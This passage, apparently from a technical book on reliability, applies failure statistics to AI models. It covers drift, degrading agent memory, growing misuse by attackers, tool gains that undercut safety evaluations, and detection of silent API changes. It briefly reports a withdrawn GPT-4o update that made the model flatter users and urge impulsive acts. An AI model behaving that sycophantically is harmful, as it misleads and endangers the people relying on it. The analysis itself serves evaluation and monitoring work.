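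Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for aging in the software that loads a language model and handles users' requests. They ran the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on several kinds of serving software, including old and new versions of the popular program vLLM. Some of the vLLM runs were inside Triton, a more general server from NVIDIA. Each of the six runs lasted 36 hours, and in every one the process gradually used more memory:

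| Serving software | Memory growth per hour | Growth over 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, new engine | 1.8 KB | 1 MB |
| vLLM, new engine, in Triton | 5.9 KB | 4 MB |
| vLLM, old engine | 13 KB | 9 MB |
| Basic PyTorch server, overloaded | 31 KB | 22 MB |
| Basic PyTorch server, light load | 103 KB | 74 MB |
| vLLM, old engine, in Triton | 157 KB | 113 MB |

Even the fastest of these leaks would take almost nine months to use up a gigabyte of a server's memory. Users would not have noticed the servers getting worse over the 36 hours, since response times, throughput and the share of dropped requests stayed nearly the same. The largest change was a rise of about 2% in one server's typical response time, and that server's throughput improved slightly. Memory use on the graphics processors showed no significant trend.

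The growth rates differed almost a hundredfold although every server ran the same model, so Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that the leaks come from the surrounding software. The basic server also leaked faster under a light load than when overloaded. This suggests that hours since restart may measure this kind of aging better than the number of requests does, although each load was tested in only one run.

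The exact rates are uncertain without repeat runs, and a slower problem might not appear within 36 hours. Memory in the Triton server with the old engine also grew in sudden jumps of several megabytes, so that server is the most likely of the six to have problems eventually. Cotroneo and Cukic cite two related studies. One found memory aging in three older language models running on ordinary processors, and the other found aging in applications written by language models. None of these results is evidence that a model's answers get worse as its server keeps running.

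An operator could use such measurements to schedule restarts. At the rates in the table, the schedule would hardly matter, because most operators would restart the server to install an update long before it ran out of memory.

### Programs that decline because the world changes

David Parnas used the same phrase for something different in his 1994 paper *Software Aging*. He argued that a product ages in two ways. It becomes less useful if its owners don't update it as users' needs and expectations change, and it gradually becomes harder to modify and gains new faults when programmers who don't understand the original design change it. Meir Lehman had already described similar patterns in his laws of software evolution, which state that a program used in the real world must keep adapting or it becomes less satisfactory, and that its complexity increases unless someone works to reduce it.

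A restart can't cure either kind of decline. A payroll program that applies last year's tax rates will still apply them after the server restarts. The program gives the same answers as before, so it has not deteriorated, but the correct answers have changed. A similar change, known as drift, can affect an AI model.

Programmers can introduce new faults when they change software, so its age is often better measured in changes than in days. Suppose each fix introduces r new faults on average. Removing 100 original faults, and any that the fixes introduce, then takes 100/(1 − r) fixes, which is 125 if r is 0.2 and 200 if r is 0.5. If r reaches 1, programmers add faults as fast as they remove them, and Linger writes that it was not unusual for products to reach this point. The failure rate of such a product can rise with calendar age, but a version that programmers leave alone does not change.

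### Copies, replacements and restarts

Replacing a worn bearing with an identical new one restores the lost metal, but an identical copy of a program has the same faults and, given the same inputs, the same hazard. Only a different version can lower the hazard, and it might raise it instead. A restart helps when the problem is in the program's state, but the fault that damages the state remains, so the aging begins again. This is why the 787 needed a shutdown every 120 days until Boeing supplied new software.

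Identical copies also don't fail independently. Two servers that receive different requests may fail at different times, but a request that breaks one will usually break the other. Copies that age can also fail together. The 787's four control units would have done so if they had started at the same moment. Starting them on different days would have kept their counters from overflowing together, but it wouldn't help with a fault that depends only on the input. Butler and Finelli doubt that engineers can assume independence even when separate teams write different versions of a program, so there is much less reason to assume it for a backup running the same version.

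Ordinary use doesn't alter a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, just as it doesn't alter a program's instructions. An operator can treat the serving process as something that ages and restart it on a schedule, but a restart won't repair a lasting fault in the model. If a model with unchanged weights starts to fail more often and a restart doesn't help, the operator has to look for a change outside the weights, such as new kinds of requests or notes an agent saved from earlier tasks.

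## Why can an unchanged AI model fail more often as time passes?

A model with fixed weights can start to fail more often for four main reasons. The world may have changed since training, an agent's stored notes may have deteriorated, attackers may have learned how to misuse the model, or people may have found ways to draw out more of its capabilities. The operator needs to identify the cause, because a fresh copy of the same model would help only if the problem is in the stored notes.

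### Drift

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues introduced the phrase "AI aging" and defined a model's age as the time since its last training. They collected 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They trained four standard types of prediction model on each dataset, which gave 128 combinations. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date, tested it on data from a random number of days later, and divided the later error by the error at training.

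Quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse slowly, while others held steady and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear regression on the same dataset stayed accurate throughout. In some cases the errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle.

A trained regression is a fixed formula, so its average error can keep rising only if the inputs change or their relationship to the outcome does. The choice of model determines how much a given change raises the error. Vela and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in concluding that the causes of aging lie in the models and not in the data. They chose datasets whose outcomes showed no abrupt changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcome can shift while the outcome itself looks stable. The 91% figure also doesn't show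 how large the declines were, and all four types of model they tested are much simpler than a language model.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes several kinds of drift in hospitals. A model trained on elderly patients may start to receive younger ones, a disease may become more common, or new guidelines may change the correct diagnosis for the same symptoms. In one study it describes, seven models for predicting acute kidney injury were followed for nine years. The models still ranked patients well by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to see first might not have noticed, but one that treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would have treated too many patients or too few.

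Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, compared old models with newly trained ones on the same year's patients, so a year with unusually difficult cases would affect both. Their models used the records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, to predict suicide attempts within a year. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who attempted suicide than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they expressed each loss as a share of the new model's advantage over 0.5:

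| Training method | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| Maximin | 3.47% | 5.16% |
| All past years pooled | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 6.46% | 18.0% |

ADAPT, their own method, treats mixtures of past and present models as possible futures and chooses the model that does best in the worst of them. Maximin, an older method that also guards against the worst case, lost the least performance after eight years, but it started lower, with an average AUC of 0.730 on current patients compared with 0.815 for ADAPT. If a new model has an AUC of 0.80, losing 7.65% of the amount above 0.5 lowers its AUC to 0.777, and losing 18% lowers it to 0.746. The hospital's data drifted in the same way whichever method was used, so a developer can slow this kind of aging without stopping the drift.

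Some of the drift came from identifiable events. The records span the COVID-19 pandemic and a change in hospitals' diagnosis codes. When Xiong and colleagues tested the pooled method on patients from 2020, a model trained on data up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one trained on data up to 2015.

How much a language model's performance declines depends heavily on the task. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text from one period and tested it on text from another. For each year between the two periods, F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100, fell by 7.7 points when the model guessed a politician's party from a tweet, but by only 0.26 points when it guessed the star rating of a restaurant review.

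Newer material can even be easier. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two fixed versions of GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Both were worse at predicting citations for more recent scientific papers, but did better on more recent news articles. The news questions end in 2020, so the improvement is little evidence of how models perform after deployment. They also tested 19 open models on 12 datasets and found that a score becomes a steadily worse guide to later performance as it ages, with no sudden drop at any particular age. On LiveCodeBench, a dated set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score was more than twice as large with a twelve-month-old score as with a one-month-old score.

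Tests of how well models predict news events often show steep declines in accuracy, but the questions change from month to month, so harder questions may explain some of the decline. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 correctly answered 66% of questions from before its release and 43% of those from July and August 2024. Accuracy had already dropped to 45% in the first two months, then fluctuated without a steady decline. The most likely explanation is that the model had read about the outcomes of many of the earlier events, in which case aging didn't cause most of the drop.

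Some of what looks like drift is already present when a model is released. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests coding models on successive versions of software libraries. Scores stay flat for functions that never change. For functions that do change, scores fall by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's training cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Even models with cutoffs later than every version do worse on the newest ones, which *LibEvoBench* attributes to how little code using those versions existed by the cutoff. Retraining would therefore recover only part of the loss.

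Drift depends on the date and on outside events. If a company installs a model today whose training data ended two years ago, the model is already two years out of date, and so is every other copy of it. Only a model trained on more recent data can catch up.

### How a threshold turns a decline into a failure time

A Weibull fit needs a time of failure, but drift usually lowers a model's score gradually, so the time of failure can be defined as when the score crosses a threshold. Guan and colleagues give a common rule, under which a model has degraded once its score falls more than a set margin below its validation score.

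Suppose five models start with accuracies of 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%, and each loses half a point a month. If a model fails when its accuracy reaches 80%, the weakest fails after 12 months and the best after 28. Maximum likelihood gives these values of β for three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Months until failure | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 4.0 |
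| 70% | 32, 36, 40, 44, 48 | 8.1 |

The models decline identically in all three rows. Their failures span 16 months in each row, but a lower threshold makes the failures occur later, so the spread is smaller relative to the models' age. A Weibull curve can match that only with a higher β. An engineer would interpret a β of 8.1 as severe wear-out and a β of 1.8 as fairly mild wear-out.

The threshold doesn't always have this effect. If the models start with the same accuracy and lose it at different steady rates, halving the distance to the threshold halves every failure time, which halves η but doesn't change β. If the loss grew with the square of time instead of steadily, β would be twice as high.

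Random error in the test can lower the estimated β. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a test of 400 questions has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the failure threshold is only a point or two below the starting score, some models would fail their first test by chance, and the failure record would look like infant mortality.

Vela and colleagues counted a model as accurate if its error was below a threshold of twice the original level, and plotted the share of accurate models against age. The plot resembles a survival curve, but they tested each simulated deployment at only one age, so the share can include models that would have failed at an earlier age and then recovered. Unlike a survival curve, the share can rise again where errors follow the seasons.

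An operator who has the scores should therefore record them as well as the failure dates. In the example with an 80% threshold, every model has lost three points after six months, which is six months before the first failure.

### Stored memory that deteriorates

Many AI agents keep notes between sessions, so their memory changes with use even if the model's weights stay the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark, AgingBench, to measure how this affects the agent's answers. They tested six models and ten memory systems in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions.

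In the main experiments, a program generates 50 sessions of conversation with an imaginary user, about 122,000 tokens in all. In the first eight sessions, the user mentions facts such as a library membership number or a favourite cosmetics brand. Later sessions contain similar facts about other people. The agent stores what it can after each session. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, it answers questions about the user, and a fixed rule compares its replies with the known answers.

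Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the memory can let the agent down:

- Compression loses details when the agent summarises or rewrites its notes. With GPT-4o mini, a system that rewrote its summary after every session had lost 88% of the facts by session 50, including those it had never written down.
- Interference occurs when similar entries crowd out a fact that is still in the memory. A system that stored every message and searched them for each question lost no facts, but its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50.
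- Revision errors occur when a fact changes and the agent gives an old value. One system, MemoryOS, did this for about 85% of the changed facts.
- Maintenance losses follow an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes the notes.

How much an agent ages depends on both the model and the memory. Here is the accuracy on the user's facts at sessions 8 and 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
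|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in the prompt | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search over all past messages | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Latest session plus a running summary | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

A stronger model almost eliminates the decline when it reads the whole history or edits its own notebook. A stronger model helps much less when a search tool selects the messages, because it can't use messages the tool leaves out.

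One of the notebooks shows how the losses happen. In session 4 the user said she was loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, and GPT-4o mini recorded it as a store. From session 12 the agent named a neighbour's cosmetics brand instead, although its note about VelvetEssence was still there. After session 24 it deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. By session 50 it confidently named a brand that the user's old roommate liked. The wrong answers looked as normal as right ones, so this was a hidden failure that only a question with a known answer could have revealed.

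Of the four causes, this is the closest to real wear-out. The agent itself deteriorates, its age in sessions measures its own use, and a new agent with an empty memory starts again from zero. Restarting the server does not help if the notes are on disk. Clearing the memory removes the errors but also everything useful the agent has learned about its user, a loss that does not occur when a worn bearing is replaced.

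Replacing only the model leaves the old memory in place, and a newer model won't necessarily maintain it better. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that writes the notes, then compared the result with a run in which nothing changed. A notebook kept 21 percentage points more of the facts when GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o mini, but a running summary lost 64 percentage points more when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5.

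These numbers do not measure how fast a real agent ages, because the conversations are synthetic and the 50-session version contains as much competing material as the 200-session one. Engineers would call this an accelerated life test. It shows how an agent can fail, but converting test sessions to months of service would require data from real deployments. The direct questions also make the agents look better than they would in practice. When Zhu and colleagues asked for something that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions.

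### What attackers learn

Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until something works and then tell others how. The model may therefore cause more harm in its second year than in its first, even if ordinary users notice no difference.

Most of the evidence on how fast attackers learn comes from conventional software. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) analysed a decade of security vulnerabilities and found a "honeymoon" period between a program's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. It also found that the rate of discovery depends much more on circumstances outside the software than on the software's quality. One such circumstance is popularity. More popular programs have shorter honeymoons, according to *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), which summarises this research.

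In *Blood in the Water*, Clark, Blaze and Smith point out that this pattern is odd, because the first flaws attackers find are presumably the easiest, yet they take considerably longer to find than later ones. Growth models for ordinary bugs predict the opposite, with quick discoveries at first and slower ones as the easy faults run out. Familiarity probably explains the difference, since attackers must first learn how a program works, and what they learn helps them find the next flaw.

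GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimates that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or about four years, although it says its method probably makes the figure too high. A long record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a program has no serious flaws.

Even if attackers don't get faster with practice, incidents can become more frequent. Suppose they discover new ways to misuse a model at a constant rate of m per month, nobody blocks any of them, and each one then leads to g incidents a month. After t months there are on average mt known methods and mgt incidents a month, and the expected total so far is

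mgt²/2

The total number of incidents grows as in a power-law process with a β of 2. With one discovery every two months and two incidents a month from each, the incident rate is 6 a month after half a year and 12 a month after a year. The model has not changed, and the hazard of a first discovery stays constant. If there is also a honeymoon, discoveries speed up and β is above 2.

It is hard to say how well the software figures apply to AI models. A chatbot's honeymoon could be much shorter, because anyone can experiment with it in plain language, whereas finding a flaw in an operating system takes skill. A popular model also has millions of users from the first week. But developers can often block an attack once they hear of it, which would slow the rise in failures.

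Attackers' knowledge of a model grows with the calendar time since its release and with the number of people trying to attack it. A customer who installs a year-old model is exposed immediately to the attacks already discovered, because a method that works on one copy works on the others. Some of that knowledge may also apply to a new version. Bruce Schneier notes in *Security Vulnerabilities of Legacy Code* that attackers are more likely to find vulnerabilities in older, more familiar code, and a successor that shares much of the old model's design may be familiar in the same way.

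### Better tools for the same weights

The fourth cause is that people may get more out of a model than its developers did in testing. Someone may connect it to a better search tool, write better instructions for it, or build software that lets it check its own work. For most users this is an improvement. But suppose the developer released the model because an evaluation found that it could not do something dangerous. If later tools let the model do it, that finding no longer holds.

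The AgingBench results show how much the software around a model can matter. At session 50, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 8% of the questions correctly with a running summary and 97% with the entire history in its prompt. An evaluator who had tried only the summary would have badly underestimated the model. However, the scores measure recall of facts, and both memory set-ups were available at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly such gains arrive after a release.

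*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tests models on questions about the next day's news and finds that accuracy can improve when a search tool gives the model recent articles. Accuracy still declined over time with the articles, so a better tool can raise the same model's score while drift lowers it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues also mention work on "harness scaling", in which engineers improve the software around a fixed model to help it complete longer tasks.

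A threshold also turns these gains into failure times, but here the model fails when its score rises too high. Suppose a model completes 20% of the tasks in a test of hazardous skills, and its developer considers anything below 50% safe. The model reaches 50% after three years if better tools add 10 points a year, or on the day a new tool comes out if that tool alone adds 30 points. The timing depends on what other people invent, and every copy of the model reaches the threshold at the same time. A company can control which tools its own service offers, but if the weights are public, anyone can combine them with the new tool.

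Evaluators have to use the best tools available on the day of the test, because with the old tools the model would score about 20% every time and the problem would go undetected. They also need current questions to detect drift, and a current list of attacks to cover what attackers have learned since last year. To find out whether an agent's memory has deteriorated, they have to test the deployed agent with a copy of its current memory, because a fresh agent would pass.

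### Comparing copies of different ages

Suppose a model's hazard is close to zero on 1 January, and drift or new attacks raise it by 0.01 per month, whenever a copy was installed. An operator installs some copies on 1 January and more on 1 July. For the January copies, the hazard is proportional to age, so a Weibull fit to enough of their failures would give a β of about 2. An engineer would normally read that as wear-out and consider replacing them.

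By 1 December the January copies have a hazard of 0.11 per month. The July copies are five months old but have the same hazard, and so would a copy installed that day. Replacing old copies with identical new ones would therefore not lower the hazard, even though β is well above 1. When the hazard rises because of drift, attackers' learning or better tools, an identical new copy starts at the level the older copies have already reached.

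If the cause were accumulated memory, and all the copies did the same amount of work, the July copies would have a hazard of only 0.05 on 1 December. So the operator can tell the two situations apart by comparing copies of different ages on the same date. The operator can't make this comparison if every copy started on the same day, because the copies are always the same age.

Causes tied to calendar dates also tend to affect many copies at once, so the copies' failures are not independent. For example, a change in diagnostic codes could push every copy of a hospital model below the threshold in the same month.

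## What do updates and changing use do to a failure clock?

An operator can compare old and new copies of a model only while the model stays the same, and companies rarely leave a model unchanged for long. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. GPT-5.6 launched in July 2026 (Gizchina, *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem*, 2026), and by 24 November OpenAI had set a date for retiring it (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). The amount and kind of use also change, so a model's age in days may have little to do with its risk.

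### Is a new version a new unit?

Suppose a company runs an AI service for 252 days and updates it every 42 days, so it goes through six versions. The service fails on days 56, 89, 127, 171 and 212, and each time the staff get it working again within hours. The data set an analyst gets from this log depends on what an update is taken to be:

| An update is | Data set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a new unit | Six units: five fail at ages 14, 5, 1, 3 and 2 days, and one is censored at 42 | Weibull β of 0.67 |
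| a repair | One system with five failures in 252 days | Power-law β of 1.32 |
| a changed environment | One unit under six sets of conditions | Five failures in the 70 days that fall within two weeks of an update, none in the other 182 |

In the first row, the clock restarts at every update. HBK's *Practical methods for analyzing the reliability of repairable systems* likewise treats replaced machine parts as good as new. The first row's β of 0.67 looks like infant mortality, while the second row's 1.32 looks like deterioration. Five failures are too few to distinguish either value from 1, but both could become significant in a longer log with the same pattern. The results would be compatible, because the first describes how risk changes within a version's life and the second describes how it changes from one version to the next.

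A newly trained model is closest to a new unit. But successive models differ from one another, unlike replacement bearings of the same type, so six of them are not six draws from one population. A patch that removes a known fault is a repair. If the company changes only the serving software or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the weights are the same unit in a new environment.

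In many updates, the company keeps the expensive pre-trained model and repeats only the cheaper fine-tuning. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 commentary, argues that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training and stay largely the same, while fine-tuning can change its behaviour a lot. It therefore makes sense to keep the clock running through such an update if failure means that the model can do something dangerous, but the clock should probably restart if failure means that the model gives bad advice.

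### What a six-week life hides

If a model is updated every six weeks, each version that hasn't failed by then becomes a censored observation at 42 days. Records of a thousand versions would give a good estimate of the hazard in the first six weeks but no information about the seventh week.

Suppose each version has a constant hazard of 0.02 per month from ordinary faults, and also wears out with a β of 3 and an η of 12 months. At one year, the wear-out hazard would be 0.25 per month, more than twelve times the constant part. Among 1,000 versions that retire at six weeks, though, ordinary faults would cause about 27 failures and wear-out only one or two, so the fitted β would be close to 1.

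Models will reach ages for which nobody has any records if a hospital keeps one version for two years because a regulator approved it, or if a company runs downloaded weights and never replaces them. An operator who always updates on time doesn't have this problem.

### A failure rate that moves in jumps

On a graph of the service's failure rate over calendar time, the curve jumps up or down whenever the company installs an update. Between updates it follows whatever course the current version takes. If version j goes live on date uⱼ and has a failure rate of hⱼ at each age, then until the next update the service's rate is

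h(t) = hⱼ(t − uⱼ)

A smooth curve fitted across the jumps can be badly misleading. Suppose a service runs four versions for equal lengths of time. Three of them cause one incident a week and the fourth causes five. If the bad version comes last, a power-law fit to a long record gives a β of about 1.8. If it comes first, β is about 0.6. No version gets better or worse with age, so the two values differ only because of when the bad version ran.

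The jumps can disappear when an analyst adds up failures across many services. Suppose 600 services are each updated every six weeks, and each has a failure rate of 0.01 per day in the week after an update and 0.001 per day for the next five weeks. If they all update on the same Monday, there will be about 6 failures a day that week and 0.6 a day for the next five. If their updates are spread evenly over the six weeks, about 100 services are in their first week on any date, and the total is about 1.5 failures a day all year.

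In 1960, Drenick proved a general result of this kind for a machine that fails when any one of its many components fails, and whose mechanics immediately repair or replace the failed component. Collins and Huzurbazar explain in *Revisiting Drenick’s failure law of complex equipment* that the times between such a machine's failures approach an exponential distribution, whatever the distribution of the components' lifetimes. Mechanics replace the components at different times, so the machine eventually contains components at every stage of life, and their rising and falling hazards average out.

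The result requires components that fail independently and enough time for their ages to spread out. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* warns that equipment often doesn't last long enough for this. AI services can also easily fail to be independent, because one provider's update may reach thousands of customers on the same day. Where both requirements hold, a constant rate in an industry-wide list of incidents is no evidence that each service has a constant rate, since every service could be most likely to fail in the week after an update.

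### Updates that caused failures

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that every number in the test was prime, and tried 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. On this evidence, GPT-4 had only changed its usual guess. The article also objected that the coding test counted an answer as a failure if the model added explanatory text, and never checked whether the code was correct.

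Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 must have recognised many of the composites. The critics probably got a different result because they used only composites with no factor below 30. Most composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and are easy to spot. The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped working through the problem when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. So the update did make GPT-4 worse at this task as users would have posed it, but the first figures greatly exaggerated the loss of ability.

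OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. The update had done well in tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

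Restoring the previous version complicates the failure clock. If each version counts as a unit, the new version failed at an age of about three days, while the old version left service for a few days and then came back. The old version's clock should resume where it stopped, but in a log that records only installation dates, it would appear as a new unit.

A model can also fail after an update that doesn't change its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Plotted against the model's age, this twentyfold rise in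 26 days would look like very rapid wear-out.

A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third made some servers drop the most probable next word. These faults affected several models in the same few weeks, including Opus 4.1 and probably Opus 3, which was more than a year older. The models' ages at failure are therefore no evidence of how Claude models age.

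Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it first, but their complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported mitigations for all the known causes on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. The first fault began on 5 August, so an analyst who took failure dates from such a log could easily date a failure several weeks late.

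Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, and told the model to keep its answers short. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic found that the length limit lowered scores by 3% only after running a wider set of evaluations than usual.

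These failures lasted between four days and about five weeks:

| Failure | Began | Company reversed or fixed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
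| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The failures lasted 16 days on average. A test every three months would have had less than a one-in-five chance of falling within a failure of that length, and even then might not have detected it. Testing only the programming interface (API) through which other companies use the models would also have missed the Claude Code problems, because the API was not affected. An operator has to test the whole product that users receive.

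These cases show that an update can cause a failure within days even when the release tests look good, and that an update can make one model better and another worse. In AgingBench, model swaps similarly helped one kind of agent memory and harmed another. We can't use the companies' cases to estimate how often updates cause failures, because the companies chose to publish them.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

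A company that uses a model through another company's API may not know when the model changes, and therefore when to restart the failure clock. A full benchmark could reveal the change but costs too much to run every hour, so researchers have looked for very cheap tests that detect almost any change.

A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these logarithms. The values fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares the average of several readings from before a given date with the average of several from after it. It then repeatedly shuffles the readings between the two groups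 to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

The method achieved an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. The AUC here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. A test with 100 algebra questions achieved 0.878, but running it every hour would cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the new method.

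They then monitored 189 API endpoints, each offering one model from one provider, for a combined 42.8 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If every endpoint changed at that rate, about one in five would change in any three-month period. The rate ranged from zero among OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks. No provider confirmed a change. Two refused to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply.

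Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that detects changes to a model from its answers alone. It doesn't need log probabilities, which are available from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply. At the lowest temperature, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable token, such a prompt sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer.

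The method finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping the ones that produce different replies. It found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the AUC was 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only replies had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost.

In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. One matched a provider's public notice that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. This is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. But it is weak evidence that changes have become more common, because there were only eight changes and most of the endpoints were cheap ones.

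Both methods compare a service with its own past, so they can't detect a provider that has served the wrong model from the start. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the service with an authentic copy that the auditor runs, which works only if the auditor can obtain the model's weights.

A monitor that sends few requests can also miss a rare fault. A monitor sending Sonnet 4 fifteen independent requests a day in early August 2025, when the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, would have had an 11% chance per day of encountering the fault. At 16% of requests, the chance would have been 93%. An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the model is worse. The operator can use it to set a date for the clock and trigger a re-evaluation.

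### How growing use imitates wear-out

Even if nobody updates a model, growth in its use can make its failures look like wear-out. Suppose each query has the same small probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, and the model receives ct queries on day t. The total number of queries up to day t is then

N(t) = ct²/2

As with ordinary software that has fixed faults, the chance that none of those queries causes a failure is almost exactly

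S(t) = exp(−pct²/2)

This is a Weibull survival function with a β of 2 and an η of √(2/(pc)). If p is one in a million and use grows by 100 queries a day every day, η is 141 days:

| Day | Queries that day | Queries so far | Models still without a failure | Hazard per day | Hazard per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 125,000 | 88% | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 61% | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
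| 200 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 14% | 0.020 | 0.000001 |

The daily hazard doubles whenever the model's age doubles, although the model is just as likely to fail on its two-millionth query as on its first. Replacing it with an identical copy that takes over the same traffic would not prevent any failures.

More generally, if daily use is ct^a, with a greater than −1, the total number of queries is ct^(a+1)/(a + 1) and

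S(t) = exp[−pct^(a+1)/(a + 1)]

so β = a + 1. Use that grows with the square root of time gives a β of 1.5, and use that grows with the square of time gives a β of 3. If use declines in proportion to 1/√t, perhaps because customers are moving to a newer model, β is 0.5 and the old model seems to be getting more reliable. If use grows by a fixed percentage each week, the ages at failure don't follow a Weibull distribution at all, but a fit would still usually give a β above 1.

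Measuring age in queries solves this. The probability of surviving N queries is exp(−pN), which is a Weibull function with a β of 1 and an η of 1/p, regardless of how use has grown. The operator needs the query count at each failure and the current count for every model that hasn't failed. The same applies to repeated failures, whose expected number by day t is pct²/2, so a power-law fit gives a β of 2 in days and 1 in queries.

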